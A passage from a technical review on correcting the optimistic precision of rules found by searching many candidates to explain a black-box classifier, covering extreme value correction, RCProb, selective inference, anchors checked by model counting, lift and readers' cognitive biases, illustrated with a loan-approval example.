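The method assumes that luck adds as much to the winner's score in the real data as it does in shuffled data. Shuffling the lender's predictions gives every rule a true precision of 60%, but all 1,000 candidates in the earlier example had a true precision of 80%, so a rule needed much less luck to reach 94%. The correction would lower the winner's score from 94% (47 approvals out of 50) to 86%, still six points above its true precision.

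The later version also describes a pessimistic correction, which assumes that all the candidates are equally good. The best of 1,000 independent rules, each with a true precision of 77%, would score 47 out of 50 on average, so this correction would lower a score of 47 out of 50 to about 77%. If one rule is far better than all the others, its raw score is almost unbiased and any correction makes it too low. The right correction depends on how the true precisions are spread among the candidates, which the lender doesn't know. The researchers leave open whether the bootstrap, which resamples the real data without destroying its patterns, could estimate more accurately how much luck inflates the score.

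The correction also assumes that the chi-squared approximation holds, but the approximation is poor for rules that cover only a few records. The fixed scale of 2 comes from a result about independent scores, whereas real rules overlap. Overlap changes the parameters of the Gumbel distribution but not its general shape, so the later version fits both parameters to the shuffled results. The correction also treats rule coverage as unbiased, but coverage may be biased if the search selects for high coverage.

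In ordered rule lists, the correction becomes too strict for later rules. Programs compute μ once, from the whole dataset, but separate-and-conquer removes the covered records after each rule, so later searches have fewer records and fewer effective candidates. Možina and colleagues considered recomputing the parameters after every rule but judged it impractical.

### Smoothing inside the search: RCProb

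RCProb is meant to keep extreme figures out of the search, and it has no term for the number of candidates. Obregon built it on RuleCOSI+, whose figures are raw proportions from the training data.

When RCProb considers a merged rule r, it doesn't count the records that meet all the conditions. It combines evidence from each condition a separately, in what statisticians call a naive Bayes estimate:

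p_NB(y | r) ∝ p(y) × Π_a p(a | y),

where

p(y) = (N_y + η) / (n + Cη) and p(a | y) = (N_{a,y} + η) / (N_y + 2η).

Here n is the number of training records, C the number of classes, N_y the number of records in class y, and N_{a,y} the number of those that meet condition a. The constant η is 1, as in the Laplace estimate. A single condition usually covers many more records than the whole rule, so a few records that favor the rule by chance have less influence. However, the estimate assumes that the conditions are independent within each class.

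After the search has simplified the rules, RCProb counts the N_r records that each rule covers and the N_{r,y} among them that belong to class y. It computes an m-estimate,

p̃(y | r) = (N_{r,y} + τ_r q_{r,y}) / (N_r + τ_r), with τ_r = min(5, N_r),

whose prior q_r is the ensemble's own class distribution for that region. For a random forest, q_r starts as the class shares in the leaf that supplied the rule. When two rules merge, the program multiplies their shares and rescales them to add up to 1, so leaves with 70% and 80% repayment give a prior of 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or 90%. The final figure mixes the two estimates:

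p̂(y | r) = λ × p_NB(y | r) + (1 − λ) × p̃(y | r), with λ = N_r / (N_r + 50).

For the loan rule, suppose the model approves 320 of the 400 applicants who have held the same job for ten years and 225 of the 300 who want less than $5,000. The naive Bayes estimate is then 88.7%. With a prior of 90%, the m-estimate is (47 + 4.5)/55, or 93.6%. Because the support is 50, the two estimates have equal weight, and the final figure is their average, 91.2%.

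As support grows, RCProb gives more weight to naive Bayes, whereas most smoothing methods give more weight to the exact count. If every count in the example were 100 times as large, the rule would cover 5,000 applicants, of whom the model approved 4,700. A Wilson interval for a rule fixed in advance would run from 93.3% to 94.6%, but RCProb would report 88.9%. This error comes from the independence assumption, so more data would not remove it.

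Obregon's sensitivity check nevertheless somewhat supports this choice. Raising the constant from 50 to 400, which gives the exact count more weight, slightly worsened the probabilities for both kinds of ensemble. The exact counts come from the same records that guided the search, so it may help to rely on them less.

### The RCProb experiments

Obregon compared RCProb with RuleCOSI+ on 23 datasets of 90 to 17,898 records each, 18 with two classes and five with more. For each dataset, he repeated five-fold cross-validation three times, with random forests and with gradient boosting, and gave RCProb and RuleCOSI+ the same trained ensembles.

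His main measure was log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the rule list gives to the true class. RCProb reduced log-loss by a median of 71.9% for random forests and 62.5% for gradient boosting, and had the lower log-loss on 21 of the 23 datasets for each type of ensemble. It also produced almost 40% fewer rules, with no statistically significant change in agreement with the ensemble's predictions.

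Log-loss penalizes false certainty very heavily. Obregon set a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ on the probabilities, so a rule with a reported probability of 100% incurs a penalty of 34.5 each time it is wrong, compared with 4.6 for a rule with 99%. If a rule list gave 100% to the wrong class on one record in 20, those errors alone would raise its log-loss to 1.7, which is about the average for RuleCOSI+ with gradient boosting. Much of the improvement could therefore come from replacing 100% with slightly lower figures. The Brier score, which uses squared errors and has no such extreme penalty, showed no significant difference.

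The gaps for individual rules show the problem more directly. The table shows the reported probability minus the proportion in held-out records, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the reported figure was too high.

| Held-out records per rule | RuleCOSI+, forest | RCProb, forest | RuleCOSI+, boosting | RCProb, boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 19.3 | 13.1 | 20.8 | 13.0 |
| 10–29 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 6.4 |
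| 30–99 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 100 or more | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

RCProb reduced the gap most for rules that applied to fewer than ten held-out records, but the remaining 13-point gap is large. For rules that applied to 30 to 99 records, its figures had larger errors than the raw proportions. The averages exclude rules that applied to no held-out records, which made up 23% to 39% of the rules, depending on the method and the ensemble.

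In data on a freezing treatment for warts, for example, RuleCOSI+ and RCProb both found the rule that treatment succeeds if the patient is 50 or younger and had the warts for no more than 8.125 months. All 33 training patients who met these conditions recovered. RuleCOSI+ reported a confidence of 100% for the rule, and RCProb reported 95.6%. In the held-out data, the treatment worked for six of the seven patients the rule covered, but seven patients are too few to show which figure was closer.

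Obregon also tested whether the RuleCOSI+ figures could be corrected afterwards. On six datasets, he used 60% of the records to build the model and rules, 20% to calibrate and 20% to test. Temperature scaling, a standard calibration method, makes all the probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor chosen on the calibration records.

| Log-loss | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
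| RuleCOSI+, uncorrected | 1.139 | 0.967 |
| RuleCOSI+ with temperature scaling | 0.290 | 0.269 |
| RuleCOSI+ with a more flexible calibration method | 0.247 | 0.228 |
| RCProb, uncorrected | 0.248 | 0.235 |
| RCProb with temperature scaling | 0.222 | 0.222 |

Calibration removed most of the excess log-loss, and the more flexible method brought RuleCOSI+ level with RCProb, although that method could also change the predicted class. RCProb's main practical advantage is that it needs no calibration records. Calibration is also less useful for quoting a single rule. If two rules predict the same class with a reported probability of 100%, as often happens with RuleCOSI+, temperature scaling gives both the same new figure, even if one is reliable and the other reached 100% by chance.

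The experiments don't show how much of the original error came from the search. Obregon considers selection a plausible explanation but says he did not test it separately from other causes, such as small counts.

### Applying the corrections to precision

Both Možina and colleagues and Obregon tested their methods against true labels, so their results concern rule accuracy. To correct precision instead, an analyst would replace the true labels with f's predictions before running either method. The formulas stay the same, but there are two complications.

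A rule with a perfect score is more likely to be truly perfect if it was scored against a model's predictions than against real outcomes. Extreme value correction can't distinguish truly perfect rules from those that scored perfectly by chance. With 1,000 independent candidates, it would lower a score of 50 out of 50 to about 96% in either case. It is therefore likely to overcorrect precision more often than rule accuracy.

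RCProb's prior comes from the class shares in a forest's leaves, which describe the training labels rather than the forest's predictions. If 70% of the applicants in a region repaid, and every tree has a leaf with that share, the forest will predict repayment for all of them. A rule for that region therefore has 100% precision, but RCProb's prior would pull the estimate toward 70%. The analyst would need a prior based on the model's predictions, such as its overall approval rate. Querying f on generated inputs from the region would give a better prior, but those inputs could serve as a fresh sample, which would make the correction unnecessary.

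### Inference that conditions on the selection

Another group of methods conditions on the search having chosen this rule, which limits the scores the rule could have received. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops this idea for choosing the best option from a list.

Suppose the rules' scores are independent and roughly normal, with a known standard error of five percentage points, and the winning rule scores 94%. Its score must be higher than the runner-up's, so it follows a normal curve cut off below the runner-up's score. A corrected estimate is the true value for which 94% would be the median of that truncated curve. If the runner-up scores 86%, the estimate is 93.6%, because luck probably didn't determine which rule won. If the runner-up scores 92%, the estimate drops to 86.7%.

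Extreme value correction doesn't use the runner-up, so it can't distinguish these cases. But the conditional estimate is sensitive to small differences in the runner-up's score. A runner-up with 93% would lower the estimate to about 78%, and an exact tie would leave it with no lower limit. Rules that cover 50 records have scores in steps of two percentage points, so ties are common and the normal approximation is poor. The conditional method suits a short list of rules with large supports much better than a search through thousands of narrow ones.

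Neufeld, Gao and Witten (2021), in *Tree-Values*, apply conditioning to regression trees grown by CART. They treat the inputs as fixed and assume that each record's outcome is normally distributed around its own mean with a known variance. To compare two sibling leaves, they vary the difference between the leaves' average outcomes, hold everything else in the data constant, and find the values at which CART would still produce the same two leaves. In one example, the observed difference was −14.9, and CART would have produced the same leaves for any difference from −19.8 to −1.8 or from 0.9 to 34.9. They compute the p-value from a normal distribution restricted to those ranges.

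Considering only results that would have led to the split can change a test's conclusion. Suppose two leaves differ by 15 points with a standard error of 6, and CART would have made the split only for a difference of more than 10 points in either direction. An ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.012. The restricted test gives 0.13, so the evidence that the leaves differ is weak.

Neufeld and colleagues also construct an interval for the average outcome in a single leaf. The interval contains the true average in 95% of the datasets for which CART produces that leaf. If the outcomes were f's predictions, coded as 0 and 1, the average would be the share of approvals in that leaf, so the interval would appear to be the one the lender needs.

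Bakshi and colleagues' randomized regression trees add noise to the scores used to choose each split. Because the noise also affects the choice, more datasets could have led to the same tree, so conditioning on the tree discards less information. But the noise sometimes leads to a worse split. Banerjee's noisy selection, described earlier, involves the same tradeoff.

### An exact test for binary outcomes

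Because approvals and refusals are not normally distributed, *Selective Inference for CART with Binary Outcomes* (Nakamura, 2026) replaces the normal curve with a count of the possible arrangements of outcomes. The test checks whether all records in a node have the same probability of success, despite the split CART found. If they do, and the number of successes in the node is fixed, every way of distributing those successes among the records is equally likely. The test keeps only the arrangements for which CART would have made the same split and the same earlier splits, then checks whether the number of successes on the left side of the split is unusual among them.

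In a small example of this effect, six applicants are ordered by their years in the same job. The model declines the first three and approves the last three, so CART splits them in the middle. There are 20 ways to place three approvals among six applicants, and two of them put all the approvals on one side of that split. Fisher's exact test ignores the search, so it gives a p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. But CART would choose the middle split only for those two arrangements. They are equally extreme, so the p-value conditional on that split is 1. The perfect separation provides no further evidence because the choice of split already implies it.

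With more records, the test keeps some power. Nakamura simulated trees with 400 records, ten predictors and a true difference of 40 percentage points between two groups at the third level of splits. When the tree reached the intended split, the randomised version of the test detected the difference 51% to 71% of the time. The tree often failed to reach that split, so the test reached it and detected the difference in only 11% to 21% of all datasets. The guarantee also covers only one node at a time, so it does not apply to the best result chosen from several.

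### Why fixed-input methods don't fit a deterministic model

Tree-Values and Nakamura's test hold the inputs fixed and treat the outcomes as random. When f is deterministic, only the inputs are random. The lender doesn't know which applicants will arrive, but each applicant's inputs determine the prediction.

In the earlier threshold example, the rule's observed precision was too high only because no sampled input fell just below the model's cut-off. A method that holds the inputs fixed treats this source of error as a constant. In the notation of Tree-Values, the noise variance is zero, so the average prediction over the sampled inputs is known exactly (47/50 for the loan rule). An interval for that average would not measure the rule's precision on future applicants, which is what the lender wants to know.

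Nakamura's test has a related problem, which is that its null hypothesis is false at every split. The hypothesis is that everyone in a node has the same probability of approval, strictly between 0 and 1. But with a deterministic model and fixed applicants, each probability is either 0 or 1, and CART splits only nodes that contain both approvals and refusals. Rejecting the hypothesis would therefore add no information, and a large p-value would not mean that the two groups are alike.

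The methods become meaningful again if the tree can't use a field that f uses, such as income, because approvals then vary like noisy outcomes among applicants with the same visible fields. Nakamura's test checks whether the approval probability depends on the visible fields within a node. For Tree-Values, the outcomes would still not be normal, and their variance would differ from leaf to leaf. Its interval would also describe the average approval probability for the sampled applicants, which may differ from the reference distribution's average.

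*Inference on Winners* avoids the fixed-input problem because it requires only that the scores be approximately normally distributed across samples. Randomly sampled applicants produce this variation even if the model is deterministic. But the analyst needs to know how all the candidate rules' scores vary together and exactly how the search chose the winner. In a greedy search, the final rule had to beat its rivals in the last round, and its first condition had to win an earlier round. Conditioning on the last round alone would leave some of the optimism in the estimate.

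### Estimates, intervals and tests

The methods return different kinds of result, and a corrected estimate can't do the work of an interval or a test.

| Method | Result | Main obstacle for the precision of a rule from f |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme value correction | Point estimate | Measures luck in data where every rule has the base rate |
| RCProb | Point estimate | Makes no allowance for search size, and its prior describes the labels |
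| *Inference on Winners* | Point estimate and interval | Needs roughly normal scores and a selection process the analyst can describe |
| Tree-Values | Test for two leaves, interval for one leaf | Assumes normal noise at fixed inputs |
| Randomized regression trees | Intervals for leaf averages | Assumes noisy outcomes and requires a change to the tree-growing algorithm |
| Nakamura's test | Test of equal probabilities within a node | Gives no estimate of precision, and the hypothesis is false in advance if the tree sees all of f's inputs |

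A lender who can't get fresh inputs could use both a corrected estimate and a lower bound. For a search through 21,600 rules, extreme value correction gives roughly 82% for the loan rule, and the Bonferroni lower bound is 66%. Only the estimate assumes that the candidates are independent, and running the shuffles would replace that assumption with a measured value of μ.

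## What a correct figure still does not say about the model

A large fresh sample could confirm the loan rule's precision of 94% with a negligible margin of error, removing any concern that the search had inflated it. The figure would still be an average over one population of applicants. It wouldn't show how the model treats other populations, which applicants are exceptions to the rule, or whether the model uses the rule's conditions at all.

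### One rule in three populations

Suppose that, among people with long employment and small loans, the model's decision depends only on existing debt. The lender's form sorts debt into five bands, and the model approves covered applicants in the lowest three. The table shows the share of covered inputs in each band for three populations.

| Debt band | Model's decision | Real applicants | Rest of the form copied from a random applicant | All bands equally likely |
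|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | approve | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Second | approve | 30% | 28% | 20% |
| Third | approve | 14% | 22% | 20% |
| Fourth | decline | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| Highest | decline | 2% | 8% | 20% |
| **Precision of the rule** | | **94%** | **80%** | **60%** |

The 80% is the precision under the sampling Ribeiro and colleagues use for tabular data. In this example, steady employees have less debt than other applicants, and the copying removes that connection. Each of the three figures is correct for its own population.

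A rule's precision and coverage can describe different populations. In an example from Lopardo and colleagues, the anchor for a positive restaurant review consists of the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. The coverage is the share of reviews in a collection that contain all four words, while the precision comes from altered copies of a single review. The figures therefore don't show that the model calls 97% of the other reviews containing those words positive.

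A rule's precision can be much lower among real reviews than among altered copies of one review. In the earlier example of a model that requires both "great" and "food", the rule that mentions only "great" had a precision of 96.9% among the altered copies. If only 40% of real reviews with "great" also contain "food", the rule's precision among real reviews is 40%.

### Counting the inputs that support a rule

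Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, checked anchors by counting inputs instead of sampling them. They used binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all −1 or 1. A neuron outputs 1 when a sum of these values reaches a threshold. Because the sum is a whole number, the neuron's behaviour can be written as "at least k of these conditions hold", which standard methods can translate into a logical formula.

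They joined three formulas into one:

P(x, s) = Model(x, s) AND Anchor(x) AND Valid(x),

where s is the class that the network predicts for input x, and Valid(x) states which inputs are allowed. Writing # for the number of inputs that satisfy a formula,

precision = #(P(x, s) AND s = c) / #P(x, s).

If 1,000 valid inputs met an anchor's conditions and the network gave 670 of them the rule's class, the precision would be 67%.

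The formulas had between 21,000 and 75,000 variables, too many for an exact count, so the researchers used a program called ApproxMC3 that estimates the number of solutions. They generated anchors for 300 inputs from each of three datasets, with a precision threshold of 0.95. Ignatiev (2020), in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*, lists the average results:

| Dataset | Precision reported by the anchors program | Counted over all inputs | Counted over inputs near the original |
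|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Re-arrest | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Loans | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

An input counted as "near" if it met the anchor's conditions and differed from the original in at most half of the other features.

The counts are estimates, and at the settings used, ApproxMC3 guarantees each one only to within a factor of 1.8, with 80% probability. The precision is a ratio of two counts, so it could be off by a factor of 3.24, and the guarantee alone doesn't rule out a true value of 0.99. Narodytska and colleagues rely instead on earlier tests in which the typical error was about 3.7%. Errors of that size in both counts would raise the measured 0.67 to at most 0.72, so the gap between 0.67 and 0.99 is probably real.

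They conclude that the anchors program gives unrealistically high estimates for some datasets. But the program and the count also use different populations, since the program takes the rest of each input from real records, while the count gives every allowed combination equal weight. Luck in the search is unlikely to explain a gap of 32 points, because a rule with 67% precision in the population it was sampled from would match the model on 50 samples in a row only about twice in a billion tries. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the difference in populations, and the program's 0.99 may have been accurate for the inputs it sampled.

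### Whether every possible input should count equally

Ignatiev argues that people can trust an explanation only if it holds over the whole space of possible inputs. The wording of a rule supports this view, since "if these conditions hold, the model predicts approval" isn't limited to people who applied last year. Figures from past data also give little weight to unusual applicants, although the lender may get more of them in future.

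His own standard is stricter than precision, since a rule fails if a logical search finds a single exception anywhere. For boosted trees, the search found exceptions to 80.5% of anchors on the income data, 99.4% on the re-arrest data and 3.0% on the loan data. This is a harsh test for rules whose claimed precision is only 95%. A rule that covers a billion possible inputs can have a million exceptions and still be 99.9% precise.

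The main objection to equal weights is that many combinations never occur. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from a bank's customer data, where students are unmarried and under 35, and clients with an "admin" job have a secondary education. A count over all combinations would give a married student aged 60 as much weight as a typical customer.

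Precision under equal weighting also depends on how the form groups answers. If the lender split the highest debt band into three, the model would approve three bands out of seven instead of three out of five. The loan rule's precision would drop from 60% to 43%, with no change in the model or the applicants.

Unrealistic inputs can also help a dishonest developer hide what a model does. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how to build a classifier that uses race for realistic inputs but switches to a harmless feature when an input looks artificial. LIME, which explains a prediction by running the model on artificial inputs, ranked the harmless feature first in all 200 explanations that Shrotri and colleagues computed on the re-arrest data. When they allowed only inputs that differed in at most two features from each of three similar records, race ranked first in 60% of explanations. These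 explanations were weighted lists of features rather than rules, but the same trick could make a rule about the harmless feature look precise on artificial inputs.

Shrotri and colleagues' method, CLIME, is a compromise between the two standards. The user writes logical constraints that describe which inputs are possible or of interest, and CLIME samples almost uniformly from the inputs that satisfy them. It then fits a linear surrogate and estimates, to a chosen accuracy, the surrogate's fidelity to the model over all inputs that satisfy the constraints.

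The choice of constraints can change fidelity greatly. For the bank's models, average fidelity was 0.90 without constraints and 0.89 with constraints that excluded impossible customers. It rose to 0.98 when the researchers also restricted the inputs to clients the bank had never contacted. On the income data, fidelity was 0.68 for men without a college degree and 0.98 for the subset with no information on capital gains or losses. Narrowing the population can show where a simple explanation works, but an analyst who tries many constraints and reports the best fidelity is running another search.

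The better standard depends on the question. The lender needs the real distribution to find out how many of its applicants a rule describes wrongly. An engineer who wants to know how the model might behave on inputs it has never received learns more from counting all combinations of input values, preferably after excluding those that cannot occur.

### The base rate and lift

Even within a single population, precision means little without the base rate. Lift is the ratio of the two:

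lift = P(f(x) = c | A(x) = 1) / P(f(x) = c).

The lender's model approves 60% of all applicants, so the loan rule has a lift of 0.94/0.60, or 1.57. If a model approved 95% of applicants, a rule with 94% precision would have a lift of 0.99. Guessing "approved" for every applicant would then be right 95% of the time, slightly more often than the rule is for the applicants it covers.

A fixed precision threshold doesn't account for how often the model predicts each class. If a model gives the same class to 96% of inputs, even a rule with no conditions passes a threshold of 0.95. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the models behind their example rules for tabular data on datasets balanced so that the classes were equally common. If a model's predictions are also split evenly between two classes, a rule with 95% precision has a lift of 1.9. The same precision would mean much less for a model that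 nearly always predicts one class.

Lift can also be misleading. It can't exceed one divided by the base rate, so its maximum is 1.05 for the model that approves 95% of applicants. A rule with 99% precision would have a lift of only 1.04, although the model would decline 1% of the applicants the rule covers, compared with 5% of all applicants. When a class is rare, a poor rule can have a high lift. If a model flags 1% of payments as fraud, a rule with 30% precision has a lift of 30 but is wrong about 70% of the payments it covers.

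The precision and the base rate must come from the same population. In the debt example, the loan rule's precision is 60% when all bands are equally likely. The model also approves 60% of real applicants, but that match doesn't make the rule useless. If the model approved only 20% of all possible forms, the rule's lift in that population would be 3.

A high lift also doesn't show that every condition contributes to it, which is why Webb compares each rule with its shorter versions. If long employment alone gave a precision of 94%, the loan size would add nothing, but the full rule's lift over the base rate would still be 1.57.

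### Where the exceptions are

A rule's precision doesn't show which inputs are the exceptions. Suppose a rule that predicts approval covers 1,000 applicants, and the model approves 950 of them, for a precision of 95%. The 50 it declines are all the self-employed applicants in the group, so the rule is wrong for every self-employed person it covers. If the model instead declined about 5% of the employees and about 5% of the self-employed, still 50 people in total, the rule would have the same coverage, precision and binomial interval.

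A self-employed applicant who relied on the first rule would expect approval but would certainly be rejected. Adding the condition "is an employee" would raise the precision to 100% and lose only 5% of the covered applicants, but a reader couldn't tell this from the original figures.

With a deterministic model, the exceptions to a rule cluster in particular regions of the input space, such as the two highest debt bands in the earlier table. This is most harmful when such a region matches a recognisable group of people, because the rule then misleads that whole group.

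In Ignatiev's example from a small dataset of animals, the anchors program explained the prediction for a pit viper with the rule that an animal without hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad also meets these conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. Ignatiev found many similar exceptions. Logical reasoning about the model produced a rule with no exceptions among all possible inputs. Under that rule, an animal with a backbone and a tail but no feathers, milk, fins or legs is a reptile.

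Finding a cluster of exceptions takes enough exceptions to compare. The loan rule has only three among its 50 covered applications. Suppose ten of the 50 applicants are self-employed and all three exceptions are among them. If the exceptions were spread at random, the probability of this would be

(10 × 9 × 8) / (50 × 49 × 48) = 0.006.

An analyst who checked twenty attributes for such a pattern would have to multiply that probability by twenty, which gives 12%, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. With 50 exceptions among 1,000 applicants, anyone who sorted the exceptions by type of employment would see the pattern clearly.

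### Different rules with equal figures

A rule can predict a model's output accurately even if the model ignores all of the rule's conditions. Suppose the lender's model approves everyone who earns more than $40,000 and declines everyone else. Of all applicants, 60% earn that much, as do 94% of those with long employment and small loans. The loan rule then has 94% precision and a lift of 1.57, but the model doesn't use employment or loan size. An applicant who asked for a smaller loan because of the rule would get the same decision.

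One way to detect this is to keep the rule's features fixed and vary the others independently. If the program copies the rest of the form from a random applicant, the covered inputs get incomes typical of all applicants, and the rule's precision drops to the base rate of 60%. This shows that the rule's conditions don't affect the decision. The best argument for using artificial inputs is that they expose the difference by breaking the natural link between employment and income.

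Sometimes features are so closely linked that real data can't separate them. In the bank data, three facts hold for exactly the same clients: they have had no previous contact, the time since their last contact is undefined, and the outcome of their last campaign is unknown. Rules based on any one of these facts therefore have identical coverage and precision for every model. Only impossible inputs, such as a client with no previous contact but a known outcome, could show which of the three a model uses, and the model's response to them might not matter for any real client.

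Rules with no conditions in common can also have nearly equal figures. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) gives two rules for poisonous mushrooms that came from different search formulas. One requires only a foul odour and covers 2,160 mushrooms. The other requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring, and covers 2,192. Neither has any exceptions. The program learned both rules from true labels, but a model that classified every mushroom correctly would also agree with both, whichever features it used.

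Many rules can pass even when the features aren't correlated. If a model is very confident about a text, removing a few words rarely changes its prediction, so many small sets of words make equally good anchors. Lopardo and colleagues report that the default software then picks one more or less at random. They compared the software's anchors for simple linear classifiers with the words that contributed most to each prediction. On Yelp reviews, the average overlap was 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.80 for reviews where the model's confidence was below 75%, because fewer anchors could pass.

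They also proved that an exhaustive search using exact precisions never includes a word that the model ignores. The ordinary program lacks this guarantee because it estimates precision from samples, so it can include an irrelevant word in the rule. A high precision therefore doesn't mean that every word in an anchor mattered to the model.

### How people read the figures

People can misread a rule's figures even when the figures are correct and complete. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) applies findings about twenty biases and related effects to if-then rules. One of them is insensitivity to sample size, the tendency to give too much weight to how strong evidence looks and too little to how much there is. In a well-known experiment, participants were asked whether a large or a small hospital would record more days on which over 60% of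 newborns were boys. Only 22% correctly chose the small hospital, where the daily share varies more.

A rule's confidence measures the strength of the evidence, and its support measures the amount. The review compares two film rules, one with 80% confidence and 10% support and the other with 90% confidence and 1% support, and suggests that readers will tend to favour the second. In a dataset of 1,000 films, the first rule would be right for 80 of 100 films and the second for 9 of 10. Their Wilson intervals would be 71% to 87% and 60% to 98%, so the data wouldn't show that the second rule was better.

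Stating support as a percentage may make the problem worse, because some people judge a sample by its share of the population instead of its size. A rule covering 2.5% of 2,000 applications has a support of 50, while one covering 2.5% of 200,000 has a support of 5,000 and an interval about a tenth as wide. Kliegr and colleagues recommend absolute counts and intervals for this reason. They also warn that people are most overconfident when evidence is strong but scarce, as with a rule that has high confidence and low support. Search programs often favour such rules too, so having a person choose from the program's list may not correct the error.

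The review applies results from psychology to machine-learning rules and calls for experiments on the rules themselves. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* reports one such experiment, in which online workers judged which of two film rules was more plausible. In one pair, one rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the other for 29 of 55 (53%). There were 32 pairs and 160 judgments in each version of the experiment. When the workers saw the figures, their preferences had a rank correlation of 0.24 with confidence and −0.08 with support, but the correlation with support was not statistically significant. Without the figures, neither correlation was significant.

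The workers saw absolute counts as well as percentages, so showing counts may not be enough to make readers consider support. But no group saw only percentages, so the experiment can't show whether the counts helped. The workers also judged which rule seemed more plausible, which isn't quite the same as judging which figure was more reliable.

Readers can also misunderstand which inputs a rule covers. Kliegr and colleagues cite an experiment in which about a quarter of participants took "and" to combine two groups instead of picking out their overlap. Suppose 400 of the lender's applicants have long employment, 300 want small loans, and 50 meet both conditions. Someone who made this mistake would think the loan rule covers 650 people instead of 50. In the experiments with online workers, adding questions about "and" to the entry quiz for mushroom rules raised the failure rate from 13% to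 44%.

Another common mistake is to reverse the rule. The model approves 94% of the applicants the loan rule covers, but the rule covers only 47 of the 1,200 applicants the model approves (3.9%). In one experiment cited in the review, about half the participants mostly gave estimates that fitted the reverse of the probability they were asked for.

The review also discusses base-rate neglect. Participants judged whether a person was an engineer or a lawyer mainly from a description, and paid little attention to how many of each were in the group. Kliegr and colleagues treat support as the base rate that readers of rules neglect. The model's overall approval rate is a closer parallel, since a reader impressed by a confidence of 94% may not ask whether the model approves 60% of applicants or 95%.

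Finally, repetition makes statements more believable. A list with all three bank rules about previous contact would describe the same clients three times, but a reader could easily mistake them for three separate findings about the model.
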